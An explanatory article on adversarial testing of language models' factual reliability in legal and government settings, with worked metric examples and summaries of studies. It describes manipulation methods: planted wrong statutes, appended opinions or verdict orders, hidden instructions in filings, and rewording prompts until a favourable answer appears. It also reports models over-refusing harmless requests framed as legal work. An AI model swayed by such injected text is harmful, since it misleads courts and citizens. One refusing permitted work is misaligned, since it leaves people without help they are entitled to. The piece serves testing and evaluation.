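# Adversarial testing of the factual reliability of language models in law and government

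## What is tested, and what makes a test adversarial

Adversarial testing means giving a computer system inputs chosen or altered to make it fail. In law and government, researchers and public bodies use it to find the conditions under which large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, give false answers about statutes, court cases or public services. The tests measure factual reliability, which is how consistently a model's statements about law, cases, rules or services match the authoritative source in force. For example, a chatbot may answer a tax question correctly, then get the same question wrong when the user misspells a word or mentions something false in passing. A test made only of clear, well-formed questions would miss this. Many published results on government chatbots come from such tests, so readers need to know which kind of test produced a figure.

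### Language models, hallucination and retrieval

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. It produces text in reply to a prompt, the question or instruction that a user types. The judiciary of England and Wales explains in its October 2025 guidance for judges, which EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reprints in full, that a public chatbot produces the most probable combination of words instead of looking up its answers in an authoritative database. The result is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

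A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Courts have fined lawyers who cited such cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two causes. First, some errors are statistically expected when nothing in the training text distinguishes a true statement from a plausible false one, as in any classification task. Second, developers score models in ways that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess, and a confident wrong guess about a filing deadline can make someone lose their case.

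Developers often try to reduce hallucination with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for the public, works this way, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the steps. The team filters government web pages to favour authoritative, up-to-date ones and splits each page into sections. When a question comes in, one component classifies it as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer. A search then compares the question with the stored sections by meaning, so the user need not use the official wording, and a second ranking moves more current and relevant types of document up the list. The language model receives the best matches with an instruction to answer only from them. One filter blocks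 inappropriate questions, and another checks the finished answer.

Retrieval reduces the room for error but does not eliminate it. The search can return the wrong page, the model can omit a condition that the right page contains, and the page itself can be outdated or false. Retrieval also creates a new way to attack the system, because anyone who can add text to the documents being searched can influence the answer without typing a question.

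### Who uses these systems

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the users of legal AI into judges, lawyers and the general public. These groups differ in how much harm a false answer does and in how likely they are to notice the error.

Judges and their staff are the newest of these users. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot of Learned Hand, a tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to act as a clerk. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), six judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, mainly in civil cases. A court spokesperson said the testing covers motions judges have already decided, though the contract also allows live cases and two kinds of criminal motion. The company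 says it tests for accuracy and bias but had published no results. One Los Angeles judge worried that colleagues would "get stuck to that initial analysis", so errors in a draft could matter even when a human signs the final ruling.

Judges' use of AI already extends beyond one pilot. Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. According to *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (Northwestern University, 2026), more than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The response rate was about 22%, so judges with an interest in AI may well be over-represented.

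AI use is more established among lawyers. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) puts it at 62% of the state's attorneys, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 53% of users. ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, was about twice as popular as the leading specialist legal product (63% against 30%). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), a national survey of more than 700 lawyers, reports a higher rate of AI use, at 83%. Lawyers can at least check a citation before filing it, but a quick check could easily miss some of the errors that Hu and colleagues list for this group, such as law from the wrong jurisdiction or incomplete coverage of the applicable law.

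Public agencies use language models to answer citizens directly, as New York City did with its MyCity chatbot for business owners. The British government officially launched GOV.UK Chat in its mobile app on 14 May 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes it as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance. It reports that 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March. People asked most about tax, driving and benefits. These users are the least able to catch a mistake, and they often describe their situation vaguely or leave out a crucial fact.

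### Why the right answer is hard to establish

A tester needs to know the right answer before calling a system's answer wrong. This is easy for a question about the boiling point of water, but harder for legal questions, which rarely have one answer that holds everywhere.

The first difficulty is that the law varies by place. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, asked an AI tool within Westlaw, the legal research platform, to compare several US states' open-meetings laws, which require public bodies to deliberate in public. For Pennsylvania the tool analysed a statute on funding municipal pensions. For Texas it substituted features of the Election Code, and for Tennessee, which does have an open-meetings law, it gave no answer. Even an accurate description of the Pennsylvania pension statute would be a wrong answer to the question. Chatbots without a legal database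 have a related weakness. According to the judicial guidance that EIN reprints, their answers about the law are based heavily on US and historic material, so an English litigant may receive a fluent account of a rule that never applied in England.

When rules change, a test's reference answers go out of date along with the systems. That same guidance for judges replaced a version only six months old. By November, a tester using reference answers based on the April text could mark a correct answer wrong. Any result on changing rules therefore needs two dates, one for the version of the law the tester used and one for when the system answered.

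Sources also differ in rank. A statute outranks an agency's guidance about it, and a court's reading of the statute can overturn the guidance. The tax publisher Ross Martin points out in *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries* that GOV.UK Chat draws on the tax authority's guidance on GOV.UK and leaves out its more detailed manuals. An answer can therefore be faithful to the guidance and still miss a point that a higher-ranking or more detailed source would settle, so a tester has to decide whether to measure faithfulness to the guidance or correctness in law.

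Omission is harder to score than any of these. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British group that publishes tax guides, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat and described the replies in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). In one question, an imagined pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether to give back the "heating payment". The chatbot answered no. That may be right for someone with no other income. But the charge that recovers the winter fuel payment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with a modest second income could owe the money. The reply went on to suggest checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped at the first line would miss this. The Government Digital Service, which develops the chatbot, evaluates factual accuracy separately from factual completeness, which means that a response includes all the necessary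 details.

### Accuracy tests, stress tests and adversarial tests

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* commits the judiciary of England and Wales to "robust testing" of the AI it adopts. People use phrases like this for quite different kinds of testing.

An ordinary accuracy test uses questions meant to resemble typical use, and its result estimates how often the system answers such questions correctly. LITRG's exercise was of this kind. It found a serious error when the chatbot said that a person who gives a house to a sister owes no capital gains tax. The law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. But nobody had designed the question to trick the system. The government's figure of 90% accuracy across all topics, which LITRG cites, also describes general performance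 and does not measure how well the chatbot handles a user who is trying to mislead it.

In a stress test, the tester makes conditions harder than usual in a way fixed beforehand, such as by using messy spelling, very long documents, or topics on which little guidance exists. Unlike in a stress test, the tester in an adversarial test looks for particular inputs that make the system fail, either by choosing them or by altering them. These inputs need not be typical.

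Whether a test is adversarial depends on how the tester picks the inputs, so the same typing error can appear in either kind of test. If a tester scatters random misspellings over 500 questions, the result shows how well the system handles careless typing. If the tester tries one misspelling after another and keeps those that flip the answer, the test is adversarial. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, note that researchers have used typing errors in this way. In practice, people use the terms loosely. The Government Digital Service, for example, writes of "red teaming" to "stress-test" GOV.UK Chat with the government's AI Security Institute. Red teaming is adversarial even when it is called a stress test, because it means people or programs deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

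The error rate from an adversarial test therefore measures how vulnerable the system is to that particular search for failures. If 30% of the questions a tester found this way drew a false answer, ordinary users may still see a far lower error rate.

### The parts of an adversarial test

Kumar and Mishra define a robust model as one whose output *f*(*x*) "remains stable or correct" when the input *x* becomes *x* + *δ*, where *δ* is a perturbation, or controlled change to the input. The distinction between stable and correct matters in law because some changes should leave the answer unchanged, while others alter a legally decisive fact and make the previous answer wrong.

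Every test of this kind rests on four choices, which the pensioner's question can illustrate. LITRG did not run the variations below.

**The adversary.** The tester imagines an adversary and decides what that person controls. Security researchers call this the threat model. In a white-box attack, the adversary can see the model's internals, such as its parameters. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only send inputs and read outputs. Outsiders who test a commercial research tool or a government chatbot nearly always have only black-box access. In legal settings, adversaries also differ in which inputs they control. A citizen controls the wording of a question, whereas an opposing party also controls documents that the court's system will read, and could hide instructions in them using text that humans can't see. Someone running a website controls pages that a system with web search may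 fetch.

Some of these adversaries are real, such as litigants with an interest in the outcome of their case and propagandists who publish false material in the hope that others will repeat it. Others stand in for people who make honest mistakes. A tester who garbles a question imitates someone typing on a phone, and a tester who slips in a false assumption imitates a citizen who has misunderstood the rules. The same person can have a stake in a case and make an honest mistake. According to the judicial guidance, unrepresented litigants now use chatbots, sometimes as their only source of help, and rarely have the skills to verify the replies. Such a litigant may put an invented case before a court, and so before the court's own AI tool, without meaning to deceive anyone.

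Attacks can alter single characters, swap words for synonyms or insert whole sentences. On the pensioner's question, a tester might misspell "pension", add the false remark that the charge ignores everything except pensions, or have the user object after a correct answer. It is good practice to change one thing at a time, because otherwise testers can't tell which change caused an error. In a simulated oral argument, Ho and Martin included a fabricated holding (a ruling the court never made) in a question, and the model accepted it and reasoned from it. One such case shows that the failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires many questions, each asked with and without the false holding.

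If a change keeps the question's legal meaning, the tester can keep the original reference answer. The correct reply to the misspelled question is still that the charge depends on total taxable income. If the tester instead adds that the pensioner also receives £4,000 a year in taxable rent, total income rises to £37,000, the charge applies, and the reference answer has to change. Someone with legal knowledge must decide whether the answer changes for every altered question, which is expensive. Mistakes can also go unnoticed, because a rewording that looks harmless to an engineer may change the meaning of a legal term.

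Before running a test, the tester sets a failure rule that defines what counts as a wrong answer. A reply that opens with "no" and mentions the threshold four sentences later could pass or fail, depending on whether the rule applies to the first line or the whole text. Refusals need a rule too. A system that declines to answer a suspicious question has told the user nothing false, but a citizen entitled to an answer goes without one.

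### Three measures and a worked example

Take a test with *N* questions. The system answers *C* of them correctly before the attack, and *R* of them correctly both before the attack and under it. Three measures follow:

- Clean accuracy = *C* / *N*
- Robust accuracy = *R* / *N*
- Attack success rate = (*C* − *R*) / *C*

Suppose a tester asks 200 questions and the system gets 160 right. The tester then attacks, and 120 of those 160 answers stay right. Clean accuracy is 160/200, or 80%. Robust accuracy is 120/200, or 60%. The attack overturned 40 of the 160 correct answers, so the attack success rate is 40/160, or 25%.

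The attack success rate has a smaller denominator than the other two because an attack can only cost the system answers it originally got right. Dividing the 40 lost answers by all 200 questions would give 20% for the same result. The choice of denominator matters when comparing studies, since Kumar and Mishra find no unified metrics for robustness in the field.

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate (here 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). An attack success rate quoted alone can therefore make a weak system look good. If a second chatbot gets only 100 of the 200 questions right and still gets 90 of those right under attack, its attack success rate is 10%, compared with 25% for the first. But a citizen would be better off with the first chatbot, which is more accurate both before the attack (80% versus 50%) and during it (60% versus 45%).

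Robust accuracy also differs from plain accuracy under attack because it does not count answers that were right only in the altered version. The first system may correctly answer some of the 40 questions it originally got wrong once the wording changes, perhaps by luck. If it gets 10 of them right, it has 130 correct answers under attack, or 65%, while its robust accuracy remains 60%.

Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some of the 40 lost answers might have changed without an attack. A careful tester repeats the unaltered questions and counts how many answers change. Sample size also limits precision. With 160 questions at risk, a measured rate of 25% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level, so a buyer can conclude very little from a three-point difference between two systems.

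The number of attempts can change the result more than any of this. A reworded question might have a 5% chance of overturning a correct answer. If the tester tries five rewordings, each with the same independent chance, and counts a success when any one of them works, the success rate rises to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The single-attempt rate is closer to the risk for a confused citizen, who usually asks once and acts on the reply. The rate after many attempts matters more when a litigant has access to the same tool as the court and can keep rewriting a filing until the tool's summary is favourable.

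## Rewording a question or changing the facts of a case

A court should decide two cases differently only when they differ in a way that matters in law. Testers can hold a language model to the same standard by altering a case and asking again. The answer should change if the alteration changes a fact on which the outcome depends, and otherwise stay the same.

In an invented case, Dana takes a bicycle from a rack outside a library, knowing it belongs to someone else and meaning to keep it. A tester asks a model which crime she has committed, and the model correctly answers theft. The tester then adds that a passer-by called it a robbery. Robbery requires force or a threat of force, and Dana used neither, so a model that now answers "robbery" has reacted to an irrelevant change. In another version, Dana owns an identical bicycle and honestly thinks she is taking her own. She is then not guilty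 of theft, because theft requires dishonesty, and a model that still answers "theft" has missed a material change.

Testers need to both reword the question and change the facts, because a model can easily pass one of these tests for a bad reason. A model that answers "theft" whenever a bicycle goes missing would give the same answer to every rewording, but it would also answer "theft" when the facts had changed so that nobody stole the bicycle.

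Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, write the standard as two conditions. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to case *x*, and *τ*(*x*) the altered case. After an irrelevant change, *f*(*τ*(*x*)) should equal *f*(*x*). After a material change, *f*(*τ*(*x*)) should equal the correct answer to the altered case. Changing the answer isn't enough, since a model that switched from theft to robbery on learning of Dana's honest mistake would still be wrong. The condition for irrelevant changes is weaker, because a model can meet it by repeating a wrong answer.

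### Attacks on the rule, the facts and the conclusion

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, built a large set of irrelevant changes for Chinese criminal law. They start from the syllogism, in which a general rule (the major premise) and the facts of a case (the minor premise) yield a conclusion, and attack each part in turn.

In this multiple-choice task, a model reads the facts of a case and picks the defendant's crime from four options, one correct and three that legal professionals easily confuse with it. Ten law graduate students helped list the confusable crimes. The cases come from two public collections, LEVEN (3,323 cases) and CAIL2018 (15,806). The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Baichuan2, ChatGLM3, a version of LLaMA 3 with extra training in Chinese, and Farui, a specialist legal model.

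They attacked the rule by imitating a search tool that fetches the wrong law. They inserted the statute for a crime easily confused with the one at issue and told the model it could refer to that statute. In a separate attack, they reworded the question to name such a crime.

The researchers attacked the facts of a case by replacing words with synonyms, adding scene-setting sentences, or appending the elements of a crime easily confused with the actual one. In Chinese criminal law, every crime has four elements: who acted, their state of mind, what they did, and which protected interest they harmed.

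To attack the conclusion, the researchers added someone's opinion about the crime or mentioned that the defendant had committed a similar crime before. They note that under Chinese law, past crimes do not affect which crime the present facts amount to.

They measured the fall in accuracy as a share of accuracy before the attack. Farui's accuracy, for example, fell from 84.9% to 55.5% under one attack, a relative drop of 34.6%. Unlike the attack success rate, this measure offsets newly wrong answers with newly correct ones, so it can understate how many answers an attack overturned. The table gives the smallest and largest drops among the five models on LEVEN. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

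| Part attacked | Change to the text | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Insert the statute for a similar crime | 2.9% | 30.6% |
| Rule | Name a similar crime in the question | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| Facts | Swap an everyday word for a synonym | −1.3% | 0.2% |
| Facts | Swap legal terms for legal synonyms | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Facts | Add the statutory elements of a similar crime | 11.2% | 36.7% |
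| Facts | Add that it was a dark night, perfect for murder | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Conclusion | Mention a similar crime in the defendant's past | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| Conclusion | Add a schoolchild's opinion | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| Conclusion | Add a lawyer's or judge's opinion | 19.3% | 44.2% |

Everyday synonyms did almost no harm, whereas legal synonyms cost every model some accuracy. This suggests that general-purpose robustness tests, which mostly swap ordinary words, would underestimate the problem in law. Opinions did the most damage, and they did more at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. (The paper's list of attacks pairs the label "judge" with a sentence about a lawyer and the reverse, so it is unclear which of the two was more persuasive.)

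The largest drops exaggerate how fragile the models were as a group, because LLaMA 3 accounts for all but two of them. The other four models dropped by between 3% and 11% when given the wrong statute, and by less than 8% when given the defendant's past. Legal experts prepared the changes to leave the facts intact, but a careful human reader could mistake the elements of another crime, placed at the end of the case facts, for further facts, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of a different case.

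Hu and colleagues tried three remedies against the added elements, on every model except GPT-3.5. Supplying the closest matching statute worked best. It cut LLaMA 3's drop under the statutory elements from 36.7% to 12.6% and helped the other three models too. An instruction to reason step by step through the four elements made little difference and made Farui slightly worse. Two worked examples cut Baichuan2's drop from 31.3% to 3.2% but raised Farui's from 12.1% to 27.3%. Retrieval was both a remedy and a point of attack in this study, since the right statute raised every model's accuracy and the wrong one lowered it, even without any attack on the facts.

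The abstract of *J&H* lists typing errors among the mistakes that lawyers ignore but that cause models to make errors. However, none of the attacks in the paper's results uses typing errors. A later study is more useful on them.

### Typing errors and substituted words

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, September 2025) compared two ways of damaging a question. It tested two versions of Google's Gemini on LEXam, a collection of law exam questions in English and German.

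The character-level attack inserted random characters into the text, with a 30% chance at each position. It had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at 74% in English and fell four percentage points from 51% in German. On open questions, which another Gemini model graded from 1 to 5, the score fell by 0.12 points in English and 0.43 in German.

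For the word-level attack, a smaller language model replaced about 15% of the words with others that fitted the context. This lowered scores in both languages and both formats, most of all on the open questions. Ioannou and colleagues conclude that changes in meaning reduce a model's performance more than changes in spelling. That is plausible, but a replacement that fits the sentence can also change the correct answer, as when "tenant" replaces "landlord". A model that reads the new question correctly could then be marked wrong. LLM graders also make errors, which matters most for the open questions.

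The researchers also attacked Meta's LLaMA, but only on XNLI, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another. The study therefore does not show how LLaMA handles an altered legal question.

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the wording of the question. Ioannou and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify clauses from online terms of service as fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. At first it tended to rate clauses as fairer than their reference labels. When they told it to focus on legal consequences and not to hesitate to give a strong classification, its accuracy on the same English clauses rose by half, to 66%. An accuracy figure for a legal task therefore applies to a model with the particular instructions it was tested on, and an agency that rewrites the instructions needs to test again.

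### Changes that should alter the answer

The two-sided suite that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026 contains 8,000 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. Each pair has an original case, an altered version and a label recording whether the applicable statutes should change. An alteration might add that a suspect surrendered, which makes the article on surrender apply, or change the suspect's role, the amount of money or the harm done.

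GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model they used as a baseline, named exactly the right set of statutes after a material change 69.1% of the time. Their own system, LexGuard, reached 77.0%. It uses GPT-5.2 too, but splits the work into steps:

1. Before any case arrives, language models translate the statutes into logical conditions, which the team then validates.
2. One copy of the model acts for the prosecution and another for the defence. Each extracts facts from the case and proposes statutes.
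3. A solver, which is a conventional program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, rejects any statute whose conditions the facts do not meet.
4. If the two sides' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the models look at the text again.

In Dana's case, the conditions for theft would include dishonesty. Her mistake was honest, so that condition would not be met, and the solver would reject the charge even if the story closely resembled a theft. But if the models extract the wrong facts, the solver can't correct them, and it handles only written statutes, not case law or deliberately vague standards. Each case takes about 107 seconds and costs about eight cents.

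The solver seems to matter, since the score for identifying specific offences on a standard set of cases fell from 79.0 to 61.0 out of 100 when the researchers removed it. By contrast, step-by-step prompting and worked examples in the style of *J&H* raised the baseline's overall score for altered cases by only about one point. LexGuard still had trouble with changes to a suspect's role or state of mind, as in Dana's second version. It scored 51% on specific offences in such cases, though there were only 24 of them. The paper's breakdown by type of change lists fewer than 300 instances in total, while the suite has 8,000.

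LexGuard's largest gains came in a test of statute confusion. The researchers grouped provisions that cover similar conduct, such as theft and fraud, and asked the system to choose only those that applied. When at least one provision applied, LexGuard picked exactly the right ones 88.7% of the time, compared with 58.6% for plain GPT-5.2. Most of GPT-5.2's errors were omissions. It missed an applicable provision in 39.4% of cases and chose a similar one that did not apply in 6.4%, while LexGuard's rates were 9.7% and 1.6%. But the improvement was uneven, and LexGuard missed the applicable provision in all four test cases on smuggling, all four on safety accidents and all four on one group of drug offences.

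The results for irrelevant changes are much weaker. For these tests, the researchers appended misleading text, such as an invented authority or an order to return a particular verdict. The attack success rate was 56.3% for plain GPT-5.2 and 49.9% for LexGuard, so the attacks still overturned about half of LexGuard's correct answers. Even this modest difference is based on very few answers. In one test, LexGuard got only four of 38 cases (10.5%) right before the attack, and two of those four right during it. The paper also reports that LexGuard got 15.7% of cases right both before and during the attacks. That share can't be higher than its accuracy during the attacks alone, which never reaches 6% in the paper's breakdown by attack. The evidence supports LexGuard as a way to tell similar statutes apart, but provides little information about how well it resists manipulation.

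A model that ignores material changes can do particular harm in criminal cases, where its errors may be mostly wrongful guilty verdicts. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term "guilty bias" for when a model keeps a guilty verdict after the fact that supported it has been removed. They built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese charges. The two cases in each pair differ in a single decisive condition, so the facts establish the charge in only one of them.

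A developer could reduce wrongful guilty verdicts just by making the model more reluctant to convict. A test containing only innocent defendants would record this as an improvement, but the paired cases also show whether the model still convicts guilty defendants. When Wang and colleagues altered the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they could reverse between 71% and 83% of the wrongful verdicts they examined, but the same alterations weakened the model's correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases. Their remedy, a small permanent edit to the model, therefore includes a penalty for disturbing verdicts that were already right.

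Newer and larger models can do far better, at least on a clean problem. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an exercise that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. An injured passenger sues the driver, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. The passenger has $750,000 in non-economic damages, which Kansas caps at $250,000 and Nebraska does not cap. A judge sitting in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which here is the state where the driver and passenger both live.

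The experiment varied the court and the place of the accident, which change the correct answer. It also varied which of the two people deserved more sympathy, which does not change it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, although Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the judges' departures may have been legitimate. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

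This is good evidence against assuming that current systems share the failures found in *J&H*, which tested models from 2023 and 2024. But the experiment covered only one dispute, in eight versions, and the file included the relevant law. It was a controlled test of legal reasoning rather than an adversarial test, because nobody searched for a wording that would make GPT-5 fail.

### Unstable answers to the same question

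Some models give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from US federal appeals in which a judge dissented. Each question contains a summary of the facts and both sides' best arguments, and the model must choose which party should win. The researchers put every question to each model 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at zero.

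Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received, though its randomness setting could not be lowered. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, and all three main models were unstable on only 24 of the 500. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found that they gave the arguments different weight but that none of the analysis was unsound.

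Panels of experienced judges had split on these questions, so the rates would presumably be much lower for a question about, say, a filing deadline. Accuracy, measured against the court's decisions, was also close to chance, between 46% and 54%.

Because answers can be this unstable, testers also need to repeat the unaltered questions. If a model favours one party in 70% of runs and the other in 30%, two runs of the same question will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and a tester could mistake that disagreement for an effect of rewording.

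Rewording a question has effects of its own. Some US judges interpret a legal text by its ordinary meaning, the way ordinary speakers would understand it. One of them, federal judge Kevin Newsom, has asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that practice on 138 insurance scenarios. They asked 15 models whether each policy covered the loss, using nine phrasings. Some phrasings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed with a statement or offered two lettered options.

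Of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 scenarios, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine phrasings. For the large LLaMA models, changing the question from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points.

This result looks worse than it is for a present-day user, for two reasons. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, because the researchers wanted to test the claim that the quantity of training text is enough. Also, in one phrasing, the models were asked whether they disagreed that someone is not covered, which confuses people too. But even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the judgments were unanimous for only a third of the items. GPT-4, the strongest model in the group, gave the same judgment under at least eight of the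 nine phrasings in 68 of the 138 scenarios.

Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party rewords a question until the model gives the answer it wants, then shows the court only that answer. Such a party needs only one favourable phrasing, so unanimity across phrasings is a sensible measure, though a strict one. A judge who consults a model could reduce the risk by asking the question in several ways and disclosing all the replies.

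Agreement with human readers was moderate at best. GPT-4's answers to the plainest phrasing predicted the majority view of human respondents 83% of the time. A later comparison, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), is more favourable. On 25 difficult questions about what is reasonable, the models' typical answers tended to fall within the range of human ones. But the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25, because the models' answers clustered while people disagreed widely. A judge who received the same reply from a model ten times might therefore wrongly conclude that the public agreed.

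### Wording that leads to a refusal

A change of wording can also determine whether the user gets an answer at all. Courts and law firms that can't send confidential files to an outside company may run a small model on their own machines. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues tested four such models in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (June 2026), using 1,000 harmless requests that touch on violence, sex, crime and similar topics. They made each request first on its own and then after an introduction in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel to a national supreme court.

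Giving a professional reason made refusals more common in three of the four models. Across the study, the increases ranged from twofold to twentyfold. In French, the supreme court introduction raised refusals by Apertus, a Swiss model, from 14 to 250 out of 1,000, and by Llama 3.1 from 165 to 461. In German, it had almost no effect on Apertus (19 to 31) but raised Llama's refusals from 160 to 521. Qwen 3 almost never refused, whatever the introduction. For Gemma 4 and Apertus in English, the legal introductions produced more refusals than a prompt that openly told the model to ignore its restrictions.

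The requests came from a general collection and were not legal questions, so the rates don't directly apply to legal work. In a small check on 30 real legal documents, Llama's refusals in English also rose, from 3 to 16. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses indirect refusals.

A test that counts only wrong answers would miss all of this. If the tester leaves refusals out of the total, measured accuracy could even rise as the model becomes less useful. Refusals would also affect some users more than others. Lawyers who handle violent or sexual offences would meet more refusals than those who draft leases, and a court working in French could get less help than one using the same model in German.

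### Stable answers that are wrong

Rewording a question tests whether a model's answers are consistent, but a model can be consistently wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label 30 items in contracts, 12 times each under varying conditions. The small model Qwen-3.5-4B was right all 12 times on 17 items and gave the same wrong label every time on two others. A measure of agreement alone would score all 19 equally well.

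Weak models can look especially steady. In the multilingual study, a small LLaMA model chose its top answer by a wider margin in Thai than in any other language. Its accuracy was also lowest in Thai, at 34% on three-option questions, because it gave nearly every question the same answer. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same judgment for all 138 insurance scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

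Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers. But it requires a verified reference answer for every question, which takes much more work than comparing a model's replies with one another. If a model had called Dana's original act a robbery under every rewording, it would have passed a test of stability, and only a tester who knew that robbery requires force would have caught the mistake.

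## Questions that contain a false statement

Some questions contain a false premise, which is testers' term for an untrue statement that the question treats as settled. The question might assume a ruling that never happened, a duty that the legislature has repealed or a wrong deadline. For example, a person who asks in what year a court overruled a decision assumes that the court did so. If the decision still stands, any year the model names is wrong, and a reliable system has to correct the misunderstanding before it answers.

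Correcting the user conflicts with working from the text in the prompt, which developers also want. When a lawyer pastes in a judgment and asks for a summary, the summary should follow the judgment. But if the prompt misstates the law, a reply that follows the prompt will too, as Dahl, Magesh and colleagues point out in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024).

Suppose a student asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage. A failing reply would be "She thought the states should decide the question for themselves." A passing reply would be "She didn't dissent. She joined Justice Kennedy's majority opinion, and the dissenters were Roberts, Scalia, Thomas and Alito." ChatGPT once made a similar error, inventing a Ginsburg dissent in that case.

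In a public-benefits example, a British parent writes, "I missed the three-month deadline for claiming Child Benefit. What other help can I get for my five-month-old?" There is no such deadline, although the government normally backdates a claim by no more than three months. A failing reply would be "You may be able to get Universal Credit and help with childcare costs." A passing reply would start with "You can still claim Child Benefit, and you should do it soon, because you can normally get only three months of back payments." The failing reply may contain no false sentences, so a grader who checked it line by line could pass it, even though the parent would lose money every week by not claiming.

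### The first large test in law

Dahl and colleagues wrote two sets of false-premise questions about real US federal cases. In one set, they asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented. In the other, they asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it has never overruled. A model passed if it did not supply the requested information. The table shows the results for Supreme Court cases, with 1,000 questions of each kind. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers asked whether each of 5,000 real Supreme Court cases existed.

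| Model | Accepted a false dissent | Accepted a false overruling | Wrong about whether a real case exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 53.1% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 82.1% | 0.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 100% | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 30.3% |

Llama 2 has by far the best scores in the first two columns, but it rejected many false dissents for a bad reason, stating that the case or the judge did not exist. Dahl and colleagues counted these answers as successes. When they added three worked examples to the prompt of the existence test, Llama 2 got every real case wrong. GPT-4 accepted most of the false dissents and failed to recognise a fifth of the real cases.

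Questions that falsely said a judge had dissented misled GPT-4 more often (84.2% of the time) when they were about federal appeals court cases, which are less famous. Dahl and colleagues worry most about people without a lawyer, who are the most likely to base a question on folk wisdom about the law and the least likely to notice the error.

All four models are now obsolete, and newer ones do better, though how much better depends on the test. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) put 51 false-premise questions about Islamic law to nine models. Six accepted more than 40% of the premises, and the worst accepted 86%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted between 18% and 25%. Auditors of commercial legal research tools have also asked such questions.

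Researchers disagree about whether models accept false premises because they don't know the law. Elmahjub and colleagues think lack of legal knowledge is a large part of the reason. Among the nine models they tested, those that accepted more false premises tended to perform worse overall (a correlation of −0.87), and they recommend training on more Islamic legal texts. They also found that worked examples in the prompt raised acceptance of false premises by 3.5 percentage points, though this is less than two questions out of 51.

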